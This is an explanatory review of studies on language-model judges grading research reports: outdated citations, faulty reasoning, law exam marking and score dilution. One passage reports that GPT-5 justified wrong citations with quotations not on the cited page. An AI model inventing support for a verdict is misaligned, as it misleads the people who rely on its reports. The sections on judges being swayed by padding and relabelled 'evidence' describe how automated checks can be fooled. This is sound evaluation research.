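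These texts made outdated citations easier to catch than they would be in a research report. In 33 of the 48 pairs, the two documents had nearly identical titles, and there the four judges caught 29 to 33 of the outdated citations. In the 15 pairs with different titles, GPT-5.5 caught 13, Gemini 11, Claude 7 and Gemma 2. Every decoy that a judge wrongly flagged also had a near-identical title. The judges seem to treat a close resemblance between two documents as a sign that one replaced the other. That is reasonable for RFCs, but a council's page from 2021 and its decision to raise a toll in 2025 may share hardly a sentence. A judge of research reports also usually lacks the newer document.

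### A record with gaps

Developers can also give the judge a record of which documents have been replaced. With a correct record, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations, but a simple program that looked up each document would do as well. The judge is therefore worth using only if it also catches problems the record doesn't cover.

Shah and colleagues therefore randomly removed 24 of the 48 replacements from the record, which then listed the replaced documents as still in force. The judges received the same texts as before, plus one line from the record, which the researchers worded in four ways. The first version gave the document's status as "in force", and the second was a statement that no replacement was recorded. The third presented the status as an unverified note from an automated tagger, and the fourth added a warning that the record was incomplete. The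 table shows how many outdated citations the judges caught among the 24 whose replacements were missing from the record.

| Judge | Texts alone | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Unverified note | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

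With the plain "in force" line, every judge missed citations it had caught from the texts, and none caught one it had missed before. Gemini approved an answer citing RFC 1142 even though the newer document in its prompt was titled "Reclassification of RFC 1142 to Historic". In 75 of the 77 misses across the four judges, the judge reported no problem, so a developer reading the verdicts would see no sign of an error.

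The second version of the line was literally true, and the judges still did much worse than when they were given only the texts, so the effect does not require a false statement in the record.

The reply format partly explains why Gemini, at least, did not report disagreements between the record and the texts. When the researchers added an option for reporting them, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 citations. GPT-5.5 used it twice, Gemma three times and Claude never.

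Relying on the record was defensible, since nothing in the first two versions of the prompt suggested that it had gaps. It also helped with the decoys, which the record correctly listed as in force. The next table shows how many of the 48 decoys each judge wrongly called replaced.

| Judge | Texts alone | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Unverified note | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
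| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The warning restored most of the catches that Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude had lost, but it also brought back most of their false alarms. If these judges had weighed each line of the record against the texts, the warning should have helped them with the gaps in the record without causing many false alarms, because the texts gave no good reason to think the decoys were out of date. Instead, they seem to have largely disregarded the record and gone back to judging from the texts. Some of the false alarms are debatable, though. All four judges flagged RFC 6810, which is formally still in force, although RFC 8210 describes a newer version of the same protocol.

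Whether the warning is worth adding depends on how common each kind of citation is. Suppose that, of 100 citations, 5 are outdated and missing from the record, and 30 point to documents that later ones have updated but not replaced. At the rates in the tables, GPT-5.5 with the warning would catch about 3 more of the outdated citations and raise 5 more false alarms.

The basic result held when the researchers removed a second random set of 24 replacements, half of which were also in the first set. Gemini's catches fell from 22 to 4, GPT-5.5's from 24 to 10, Claude's from 19 to 12 and Gemma's from 17 to 0. The ranking of the judges is much less certain, because Claude kept 10 of its 11 catches in the pilot, which used a different set of gaps.

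RFCs also have a single publisher and an exact index, which is unusual. Shah and colleagues first tried the test on Indian rules for rooftop solar panels, where they had to build the answer key themselves with AI's help. Human reviewers disagreed with the key on 18 of 60 cases, and the team did not rely on the results. For most subjects in research reports, nobody keeps even an incomplete record of what has replaced what.

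### Judges that know what changed

Language-model judges do far better when they have the current answer. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote 312 questions for *Asking For An Old Friend* about German law, whose answers depend on the version of a statute in force at the time. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The objection is valid because the requirement for a signed letter ended on 1 January 2025. In another, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order is unlawful, but it would have been allowed after the law changed that August.

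Gemini 3 Flash judged other models' answers to these questions, scoring each from 0 to 1. A legal expert independently graded 192 of them. The two sets of scores agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.85 and a kappa of 0.75. Agreement was lower on questions that required an older version of the law (0.70) than on those that required a recent amendment (0.82).

The judge's prompt included a correct answer to each question, which legal experts had checked, so the judge only had to compare two answers and did not have to work out which version of the law applied. Preparing the correct answers was much harder. A language model wrote 697 questions with answers, and the experts rejected more than half, some because the answer contained legal errors and others because the change in the law made no difference to the outcome.

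The judge in *BlindToChange* (2026) did similarly well with a simpler kind of change. It graded AI agents' answers about people who had died or changed office. One of the researchers graded 800 of the answers by the same written criteria and disagreed with the judge on only 6. The hardest answers to grade were those that mentioned the person but also noted what had changed.

Both results suggest that judges can apply a change they have been told about. A static judge grading a research report has to recall the change from training, and Prior and colleagues' results show that models can do this badly. Without sources, GPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40% of the questions about amendments made after its training. Many of the questions had only two possible outcomes, so guessing could have done about as well. None of its answers got full marks for reasoning, and it never declined to answer.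 The models were answering questions, not judging, but a judge with the same stored knowledge wouldn't know about those amendments either.

### Newer law in older cases

Models also make the reverse mistake of applying a new rule to events that an old one governs. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on real Chinese court cases. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but the older law usually still governs a loan guarantee from 2016, even if the dispute reached court in 2023. The models read the facts and the plaintiff's claims and had to name the provisions that applied, in the right version. The score is the number of provisions that both the model and the court cited, divided by the number that either cited.

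All nine models scored above 0.70 when the new law applied and below 0.25 when the old law applied. In 69–94% of the errors, depending on the model, the model cited the Civil Code where the court had used an earlier statute.

The models made these errors even though they could tell the old law from the new. When shown a provision and asked whether it came from the Civil Code or its predecessor, they answered correctly 88–100% of the time. They also did well on abstract questions about when each law applies. But they rarely used this information in a case unless something prompted them to. A short reminder to consider when the events took place and whether the new law applied to them raised GPT-5.4's score on old-law cases from 0.24 to 0.42 and a Qwen model's from 0.03 to 0.39. Claude Opus 4.6 also improved, but scored no higher than 0.13.

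The German study provides weaker evidence of the same bias. Its models did slightly better on cases from after October 2014 than on older ones, but the difference was statistically significant only when they could search the web (0.20 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1). Prior and colleagues suspect that search engines favour current versions of a statute. If so, a judge that searches the web could wrongly reject an answer that correctly applies the old law.

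None of this shows that judges share the bias, because a judge examines a finished answer and may also have the relevant texts. The best direct evidence on judging is mixed. Qwen 2.5 32B rejected nearly every old RFC, even for dates when the RFC was current, while four newer judges almost never did. Judges have also favoured texts labelled as recent, but those experiments changed only the label.

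A reminder may help judges as well. In their pilot, Shah and colleagues told four judges to check first whether a later document had replaced the cited one. The table gives balanced accuracy, calculated from the published results, on outdated citations and on old citations that were correct for their date.

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Told to check for a replacement first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.49 | 0.61 |
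| Gemma 4 26B | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.96 | 1.00 |

All four judges improved, although the gain for Gemma and Gemini was only about two verdicts. The instruction may also have made the judges quicker to flag documents that had merely been updated, which the pilot could not test because it had no decoys. Both documents were also in the prompt. Telling a judge to check for a newer toll at Eskmouth would not help if it had only the report and the council's old page.

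## Broken reasoning in well-organised reports

A report can contain only true, current and correctly cited facts and still reach a conclusion that they do not support. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument helps to locate the fault. Applied to the sentence about Eskmouth's commuters, its three main parts look like this:

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Grounds (the evidence) | Traffic on the bridge is a fifth lower than in 2019 |
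| Claim (the conclusion) | The toll has moved commuters onto the train |
| Warrant (the reason that links them) | The missing drivers were commuters, gave up driving because of the toll, and now take the train |

The grounds are true, but the report never states the warrant. Writing it out shows that the argument relies on three assumptions and fails if any of them is false. Toulmin's model also includes qualifiers, such as "probably", and rebuttals, the circumstances in which the claim would fail.

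An argument can also be circular. The report might say that the toll must have caused the fall in traffic because such tolls deter drivers, when its only evidence that they deter drivers is that same fall in traffic. Another error is to infer a cause from a correlation. If traffic is always lower in years when the toll is higher, the toll may be deterring drivers, or the council may be raising the toll to protect its income when traffic falls.

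Finally, the premises may be incompatible. A report might say that commuters make 60% of crossings, lorries 30% and tourists 25%, which adds up to 115%. Each figure may be right if they come from surveys that counted different things, but no conclusion can rest on all three.

A judge can see most of these faults in the report itself, so a lack of information is a much weaker explanation for missing them than for missing false or stale claims.

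### Eight dimensions of logical quality

*ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges find such faults. Its benchmark compares pairs of reports on the same question, ignoring factual accuracy and writing style. It divides logical quality into eight dimensions. The first three concern the organisation of the whole report, the next two the flow between ideas, and the last three the argument itself, following Toulmin. The right-hand column shows human annotators' agreement on each dimension, measured by kappa.

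| Dimension | Which report does this better? | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment and claim clarity | Answers the question with a clear position | 0.71 |
| Global coherence | Gives each section a role in the overall argument | 0.72 |
| Internal consistency | Keeps figures, definitions and positions compatible | 0.42 |
| Concept introduction | Explains new ideas before using them | 0.76 |
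| Local coherence | Makes each paragraph follow from the last | 0.68 |
| Evidence | Supports its main claims with enough relevant evidence | 0.78 |
| Warrants and causal reasoning | Explains why the evidence supports the conclusion | 0.73 |
| Qualifiers and counterpoints | States limits, exceptions and alternatives | 0.74 |

The questions came from existing research benchmarks and from two question-and-answer sites, Quora and China's Zhihu. Four language models wrote the reports from retrieved documents. Their instructions required continuous prose of at least 3,000 words in English, without lists or tables, so formatting could do little to make one report look better argued than another.

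One of the losing reports divided Chinese households into nine classes. It put 1% of households in the second class, 10% in the third, 45% in the fourth and about 25% in the last four together. It also put 80 million households in the fifth class, which is another 25% by the report's own totals. These shares add up to about 106%, even without the richest class.

A market report on cell lysis devices, which break cells open for laboratory work, said that growth in the biomedical industry had driven demand for them. It did not say which laboratory processes were growing, why breaking cells open would slow them down, or who would buy more machines. The claim may be true, but a reader cannot check how the growth led to more demand.

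The third example, on whether to resign from a job for a funded PhD at Princeton, covered the financial risks in one paragraph and the career benefits in the next, with no explanation of when the benefits would outweigh the risks. Phrases such as "from a career development perspective" made the change of subject read like a step in an argument.

### How far people and judges agreed

Three trained annotators compared each of the 1,572 pairs, and the majority verdict became the label. Claude 4.5 Sonnet first read both reports in each pair and wrote a rubric for them. For each dimension, the rubric contained a specific question, examples of a good and a bad answer, and suggestions for what to look for in the text. In an example about carbon taxes, the question is which report gives more specific evidence that a tax reduces emissions and explains how that evidence justifies the conclusion.

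To see whether the rubrics helped, Zhao and colleagues had three annotators compare reports under three conditions:

| Guidance | Kappa | Same verdict from two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 70.1% |
| Fixed definitions of the eight dimensions | 0.67 | 78.7% |
| Rubric written for the pair | 0.71 | 81.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the fixed definitions. The rise in kappa also makes the change look larger than it was. Kappa is calculated as:

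kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement, calculated from the table, was about 0.53 without guidance and 0.37 with the rubric written for the pair. This could happen if annotators without guidance rarely called a tie, since two people agree by chance more often when choosing between two options than among three. Raw agreement rose by only 12 percentage points with the rubric.

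Some of the remaining gain could come from shared prompting. Annotators given the same hints tend to notice the same passages, so they will agree more even if the hints leave out the worst fault. The annotators checked that each rubric was usable before applying it, but that check would not reveal faults the rubric left out.

Internal consistency had by far the lowest agreement, although whether two figures conflict seems more objective than whether a warrant is good enough. The difficulty is probably in finding the conflict, because the conflicting statements may be pages apart.

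The judges compared the same pairs using the same rubrics. Zhao and colleagues counted a verdict as right only if the judge chose the same winner as the annotators in both orders, so a judge that guessed at random each time would be right about a quarter of the time. The table shows agreement with people, in percent, for some of the judges. LogicJudge is a smaller model the team trained for this task.

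| Judge | Research benchmarks | Zhihu | Quora |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicJudge | 74.5 | 75.0 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 73.5 | 71.7 | 69.7 |
| o3 | 63.7 | 71.7 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5 | 62.8 | 71.6 | 70.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.6 | 70.8 | 34.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6 | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 65.7 | 41.9 | 68.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.9 | 68.2 | 62.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, thinking | 59.8 | 69.6 | 65.0 |
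| Claude 4 Sonnet | 46.1 | 56.7 | 51.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | 45.1 | 56.2 | 51.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.8 | 64.0 | 68.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, thinking | 63.7 | 64.5 | 66.0 |

LogicJudge scored highest on all three sets, but its lead is small. On the first set, which has 102 pairs on 17 questions, it beat Qwen3-Max by one pair. The identical scores for o3 and Qwen3-Max on the other two sets may be a copying error.

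"Thinking" modes made little consistent difference. They helped Gemini 3 Pro on all three sets, by 1 to 5 points. With thinking on, Claude 4 Sonnet did very slightly worse on all three, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did better on two and worse on one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning adds noise.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop of 32 points on Zhihu is too large for that explanation, since thinking lowered the same model's scores by only 2 or 3 points elsewhere. GPT-4.1's score on Quora is similarly out of line with its other two scores. A judge that started to favour whichever report came first would lose about this much, because its verdicts would change when the reports were swapped. Without the Zhihu result, there is little evidence here that thinking makes judging worse.

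### Planted defects and cosmetic changes

To see which faults judges notice, Zhao and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to edit reports from 300 sampled cases, and two annotators screened the edits. Some edits damaged only one dimension. In a report on finance, for example, one edit changed the "potential" creation of a new market infrastructure to "inevitable" and reduced the remaining challenges to minor adjustments. Judges often missed similar changes in the strength of a claim in single sentences. Another edit defined open banking narrowly in one place and broadly in another.

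Other edits were meant to leave the logic unchanged. They padded the text, added headings and signposts, strengthened cautious wording, relabelled existing statements as "evidence", or spelled out causal links with words such as "because". The judge then compared the original with the edited version.

The scoring counted a tie as a failure after a damaging edit, because the judge should have marked the damaged version down, but as a success after a cosmetic edit. The two sets of failure rates therefore can't show whether judges are worse at spotting defects or at ignoring style.

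DeepSeek-V3 missed the most defects on nearly every dimension, while GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max missed far fewer. Among the cosmetic edits, padding persuaded judges most consistently. Extra structure and relabelled evidence had smaller but noticeable effects, and stronger cautious wording had the least effect. LogicJudge resisted most of the edits but was more easily swayed by length, and it did worse on breaks between neighbouring sentences.

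Defects were easier to find in this study than in an ordinary report because the judge could compare the damaged version with the undamaged one. Its rubric also came from a model that had read both versions and suggested where to look. A judge that receives only one report will probably miss more defects.

Some of the supposed failures on cosmetic edits are also debatable. One edit arguably added a new claim, "Because these forces are acting together rather than in isolation", to a sentence about change in the financial industry. Even where an edit only makes an existing causal link explicit, under the rubric the judge should reward explicit links, so preferring the edited version would follow the instructions. Neither argument justifies preferring a padded version.

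A judge can also detect that a report has become worse without identifying what is wrong with it. Zhao and colleagues measured how often a judge criticised only the damaged dimension. o3 did this best on most dimensions, and Qwen3-Max did it worst overall. Qwen3-Max caught most of the defects but also lowered its marks on unrelated dimensions. It could help a developer choose the better of two drafts, but its marks on individual dimensions would be a poor guide to what needs fixing.

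### Did o3 fill in the missing warrants?

o3 was precise, but it failed to detect a relatively large share of missing warrants and breaks in local coherence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that judges trained for reasoning repair an argument as they read it. Given the lower traffic and the conclusion about the train, such a judge would infer that drivers had switched to the train and mark the argument as complete, even though the report never states that step.

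The experiment did not test this hypothesis. The failure rates show which defects o3 missed but not why. The wider claim about reasoning models also fits the results poorly, because GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are reasoning models too and missed far fewer defects. If the tendency to repair arguments is real, it may be particular to o3.

The idea is still plausible because models do sometimes supply support that a text lacks. When GPT-5 wrongly accepted citations to the wrong page of a court case, it often justified them with quotations that were not on the page. A direct test would be to have the judge write down the warrant for each main conclusion and quote the sentence where the report states it. If o3 regularly produced a warrant but had no sentence to quote, that would support the explanation.

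A judge can reasonably fill some gaps in an argument, because writers leave out warrants that everybody accepts. A report doesn't need to explain why hot weather increases ice cream sales, for example. But when the missing step is doubtful, as at Eskmouth, a judge that fills it in gives the report credit for an assumption its author never defended.

### Ten pairs of sound and flawed reports

RACE, the quality score of DeepResearch Bench, has no separate mark for reasoning, and the closest of its four criteria is insight. Ben Avraham and colleagues tested how far the score falls when a report's argument is broken. They wrote ten questions, such as how a 10% price cut would affect an online shop's sales next month and how climate change will affect crop yields over 20 years. For each question, a research agent wrote two equally fluent reports from the same sources, one sound and one with planted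 flaws, including circular reasoning, unsupported causal claims, false comparisons and selective evidence.

The team also scored the reports with its own measure, Reasoning Quality. An agent with web search writes difficult questions about the topic, each with a plan for checking the answer. A second agent follows the plan to extract the report's chain of reasoning and compare it with outside evidence that the agent finds. It starts from 10 points and deducts points for gaps in logic, unsupported inferences and counter-evidence that the report ignores.

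On average, the flawed reports lost about 9% of their RACE score and 40% of their Reasoning Quality score. Several of them got a higher RACE score than the sound report on the same question.

The gap between 9% and 40% exaggerates the difference between the two judges, because RACE's formula compresses changes. Suppose a sound report gets the same marks as the reference, for a score of 50. If a flawed version scores 9% less, or 45.5, its marks have fallen by about 17%:

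0.833 / (0.833 + 1) = 0.455

A 40% fall in marks would reduce the RACE score by only 25%, from 50 to 37.5. The score also covers readability and instruction-following, which the planted flaws were not meant to affect, so it should fall less than a score for reasoning alone.

The reversals, in which some flawed reports scored higher, are stronger evidence against RACE. Compression cannot explain them, because with a fixed reference a report can get a higher score only if the judge gives it higher marks. Random variation between reports or runs might explain them, but then the penalty for broken reasoning was too small to distinguish from that variation.

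There is less evidence that the new measure is accurate. A judge that took points off anything unfamiliar might also produce a 40% drop, and the experiment included no cosmetic edits to rule that out. Ben Avraham and colleagues also describe no human check that the flawed reports contained their flaws and the sound ones did not. With ten pairs, a few badly made reports could noticeably shift the average.

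It is also unclear how much web search contributed. Unlike RACE, Reasoning Quality uses search and asks specific questions about the argument, and the questions may matter more for faults that are visible in the text. In a separate study, people rated the soundness of the checking plans from 0 to 1. Plans that a model wrote in one step scored 0.70, plans from an agent that worked in several steps without search scored 0.92, and adding search raised the score to 0.99. Most of the improvement therefore did not require search, although the study did not measure how many flaws each version would catch.

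### Two law exams with opposite results

Legal exams offer a further check, because examiners already mark written arguments. Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts, must write a judgment on a set case in two hours. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models take the exam. The official committee marked the models' judgments out of 100. GPT-4o then marked them using criteria from the committee's documents and a list of correct findings on the case.

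| Author of the judgment | Total, committee | Total, GPT-4o | Use of law (of 30), committee | Use of law, GPT-4o | Language (of 10), committee | Language, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 | 3 | 8 |

The committee failed all three texts, scoring them below the pass mark of 50, while GPT-4o passed them all easily. GPT-4o's scores for the best and worst texts differed by only 5 points, compared with 29 for the committee's. GPT-4o and the committee nearly agreed on the language of the two stronger texts and disagreed most about the law.

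The committee found that GPT-4.1 had invented a legal problem that was not in the case, and that Claude had cited provisions that do not exist. Bielik, a small Polish model, dated its judgment earlier than the appeal it was deciding. At first glance, GPT-4.1's text looked like a real judgment, even to the committee. GPT-4o missed most of these faults even though its prompt contained the correct findings.

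The committee may have been unusually harsh. Its members knew that AI systems had written the texts, although they denied that this influenced them. They gave no marks for use of law, in part because the models mostly repeated provisions already named in the case. But even with full marks in that category, the committee's totals for the three judgments would have been 21, 30 and 47 points below GPT-4o's. Three texts on one case are enough to show that a judge can fail this badly, but too few to show how often it does.

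In *LEXAM*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) got a much better result with exam questions from the University of Zurich's law faculty. Three legal experts independently marked 50 answers from 0 to 10. The automatic judge was a panel of GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3, and its mark was the lowest of the three models' marks.

The researchers left out one expert at a time and checked whether that expert or the panel came closer to the average of the other two. The panel came closer on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers, depending on which expert was left out. This is a good result, but the experts set a modest standard because their own marks differed by nearly two points on average, with a correlation of 0.70. In a separate comparison, the marks of four single judges differed most from the experts' marks on answers where the experts disagreed among themselves.

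A weak model cannot fully explain the Polish result, because GPT-4o passed the Zurich test on its own as well. GPT-4o was the most lenient of four judges that Fan and colleagues compared, and taking the lowest of three marks offsets that leniency, but the Zurich test did not show leniency on the scale of the Polish result.

The marking instructions probably explain more. In Zurich, two lawyers with doctoral-level training repeatedly revised the prompt and adjusted the penalties until they were satisfied with GPT-4o's marks. Their prompt tells the judge to follow the structure of a professor's model answer and to penalize wrong or invented citations. Karp and colleagues told GPT-4o to mark as critically as a senior judge, but they don't describe adjusting their prompt in a similar way by comparing GPT-4o's marks with human marks. Their prompt also listed the correct findings separately from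 the marking criteria, without saying how many points to deduct for missing one. GPT-4o could therefore award 28 out of 30 for use of law without going through the list.

The texts also differed in length. The Zurich model answers average about 250 words, while Claude's Polish judgment ran to more than 3,500. Comparing a short answer with a model answer step by step is much easier than following an argument through a long document. No experiment has separated these explanations, but running an adapted Zurich prompt on the three Polish judgments would be a simple first step.

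A deep research report is long, like the Polish judgments, but has no professor's answer to compare it with. The closest substitute is a rubric written for the case, as in ReportLogic. But the model that writes those rubrics works from the question and the reports, so if it overlooks a missing warrant, the rubric is unlikely to include a check for it.

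## How one error disappears in an overall score

If a report makes 40 claims and one of them is false, its accuracy is 39/40, or 97.5%. On a ten-point scale, the false claim lowers the score by a quarter of a point, so a judge that gives whole numbers may return a 10 with or without it.

Averaging over several criteria shrinks the difference further. If accuracy is one of four equally weighted criteria, the quarter-point loss lowers the overall mark by a sixteenth of a point. RACE, the quality score of DeepResearch Bench, then compares that mark with a reference report's. If both reports started at 8, the score would fall from 50 to 49.8.

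Random variation can hide an error even when the judge deducts for it. Suppose the judge notices the false claim and takes one point off for accuracy. Each of the other three marks has a 10% chance of being one point higher than for the correct version, and a 10% chance of being one point lower. In 22% of cases, those three marks together rise by at least one point, so the faulty version's overall mark equals or exceeds the correct version's.

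A tiny deduction for one error is sometimes right. If one of the 40 claims in a report on the Eskmouth bridge gets the length wrong, and nobody needs the length, the report still deserves a high mark. But if the user asked what it costs to drive across, one outdated toll ruins the report. An average that weights every claim equally deducts the same amount for both errors.

### Ties near the top of the scale

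Judges also tend to give most texts similar, high scores. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) took pairs of chatbot answers in which GPT-4 preferred one, and had 12 judge models score each answer separately. The table shows how two of these judges scored the preferred answer relative to the other, in percent. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

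| Judge and scale | Preferred answer higher | Tie | Preferred answer lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 1–5 | 50.1 | 42.5 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, 1–10 | 61.2 | 27.1 | 11.7 |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9 | 69.0 | 14.1 |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3 | 33.8 | 31.9 |

On the five-point scale, Llama scored the preferred answer higher in only half of the pairs, but it scored the wrong answer higher in just 7%. The rest were ties, so it missed differences between answers more often than it got them backwards. InternLM's shares of right and wrong verdicts both doubled on the longer scale, so the extra points broke ties at random and didn't make the judge any better at telling the answers apart.

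A language model's output contains a finer score than the number it prints. Before printing a mark, the model assigns a probability to each possible number n, and a developer with access to these probabilities can average over them:

score = sum of n × p(n)

If the model gives 8 a probability of 70% and 7 a probability of 30%, the weighted average score is 7.7. A false claim might shift these probabilities to 60% and 40%, which lowers the score to 7.6 but leaves 8 as the most likely mark. In Girrbach and colleagues' tests, weighted scores mostly matched the printed marks or beat them by up to five percentage points in average accuracy. But the judges were small or are now old, and they were judging chatbot answers, which are much shorter than research reports.

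### REFLECT's one-error edits

*Time to REFLECT*, the Yale and IBM study from May 2026, directly tests whether one error lowers a judge's score. It covers both final reports and search records, which contain an agent's reasoning, its searches and other tool calls, and their results.

After the team screened each record or report, an editor model added one fault to a single step or passage. Software discarded edits that made no substantive change or broke the format. Two annotators checked the remaining pairs and agreed closely (kappa = 0.86).

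The finished set has 140 pairs with a fault in the agent's reasoning, 132 with a fault in its use of tools and 200 with a fault in the report. In one reasoning pair about the search for dark matter, the original agent moves on to a second experiment, while the edited one searches again for the first, which it has already covered. The tool faults include wrong search terms and facts that no retrieved source contains. In a report on selenium in crops, the editor changed "selenate" to "selenite", which is a different compound.

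Each judge scored the two versions separately on several criteria. With K criteria, the overall score S is the average of the marks:

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

The judge succeeds on a pair only if S(original) > S(edited), and its accuracy is the share of pairs on which it succeeds. These are the results for all fourteen judges, in percent:

| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
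| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4 | 54.5 | 47.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7 | 27.3 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.1 | 34.8 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 1.5 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 50.8 | 38.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3 | 53.0 | 35.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 | 43.2 | 32.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 | 28.0 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.0 | 20.5 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.6 | 20.5 | 24.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.1 | 1.5 | 20.0 |
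| Qwen3-8B | 0.7 | 3.8 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0 | 2.3 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The best judge rated the original higher than the edited version in 45.7% of the reasoning pairs, 54.5% of the tool-use pairs and 47.5% of the report pairs. The judges' ranking is less certain. On reports, GPT-5.3-Codex beat the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B by only two pairs out of 200, and Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top on tool use but in the middle on reasoning.

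A tie counts as a failure, which explains the scores near zero. Qwen3-32B never scored the original higher in 140 reasoning pairs. A judge scoring at random would have done so dozens of times, so Qwen3-32B almost certainly gave both versions the same score nearly every time.

For the same reason, 50% is not the chance level. A judge that picked whole numbers from 1 to 10 at random would succeed 45% of the time. One that picked at random between 7 and 8 would succeed 25% of the time, and one that gave every text a 7 would never succeed. GPT-5.3-Codex's 47.5% could therefore mean that it is nearly always right when it gives the two texts different scores, like Llama on the five-point scale, or that it is close to guessing. The published accuracies count only successes, so they can't distinguish between the two.

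Some of the failures have causes other than dilution. In one report, the editor swapped two citation numbers, which a judge cannot detect without the sources or a good memory of them. In another, the editor changed "admits" to "admit". A judge could notice that slip and still reasonably give the whole report the same mark.

### Scoring one passage at a time

If a long text dilutes an error, showing the judge less text should help. *Time to REFLECT* tested this with four judges. For search records, the judge saw the question and the steps so far, and scored only the next step. For reports, it scored a single passage. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the judges used a rubric in every case.

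| Judge | Whole report | One passage | Whole search record | One step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.5 | 56.9 | 24.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.0 | 55.3 | 37.1 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5 | 34.0 | 0.7 | 20.0 |

All four judges also improved without a rubric, by 3 to 34 points, on both reports and search records. The finding therefore does not depend on one model or prompt.

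The test makes passage-by-passage judging look easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers knew which passage they had edited. With a new report, a judge has to score every passage, and someone has to combine the scores. Averaging them dilutes the error again. If one of 40 passages falls from 8 to 4, the mean falls by only 0.1.

Using the lowest passage mark keeps one error from disappearing in an overall score, but it makes false alarms matter more. Suppose a judge wrongly gives a low mark to 5% of sound passages. In a sound report with 40 passages, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. The REFLECT test compares two versions of the same passage, so it does not measure how often a judge marks down sound passages.

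### Rubrics and written reasoning

Rubrics helped all four judges find faults in reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained the most, rising on single passages from 23.2% with one overall mark to 56.9% with a rubric. On search records, the effect varied. A rubric raised GPT-5.4 from 22.9% to 37.1% on whole records but lowered Qwen3-32B from 34.3% to 21.4% on single steps. The Yale and IBM team suggest that weaker judges struggle to track a long record while giving several consistent marks.

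Part of the gain on reports may come from fewer ties. The average of several marks can fall between whole numbers, so two versions are less likely to get the same score. InternLM's results show that fewer ties can double a judge's success rate without making it better at telling the versions apart. The benefit of judging smaller pieces is harder to attribute to fewer ties, because GPT-5.4 rose from 22.9% to 56.4% on search records when both prompts asked for a single mark from 1 to 10.

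The team also had judges write two or three sentences about strengths and weaknesses before giving a score. This made rubrics more helpful, mainly for the stronger judges and mainly on reports. The team recommends writing rubrics for each individual case, as ReportLogic does.

### Errors that need the whole report

Some faults are invisible in a single passage. If one section of a report gives the Eskmouth bridge's length as 310 metres and another gives 410, each section looks fine on its own.

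*Time to REFLECT* found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro detected topical drift better when they saw the whole report. In one example, the report is about what drives universities in Ethiopia to adopt digital teaching. The original passage says that a lack of infrastructure and digital skills makes the change fragile, while the edited version discusses how badly designed learning software overloads students. The edited passage is fluent and on a related subject, so a judge needs to know the report's purpose to see that it doesn't belong. Seeing the whole record also helped the two judges detect shallow reflection, where an agent summarises its results without working out what is still missing.

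Clumsy language, conclusions without evidence and incomplete coverage were easier to detect in single passages than in the full report. The result for coverage is surprising, because a missing topic should be easiest to notice in the full report. The planted example may explain this. The editor kept every topic but cut the explanation of one financial model to a brief summary, so the edited passage was thin in itself. If the editor had removed the only section on that model, the remaining passages would have shown no fault.

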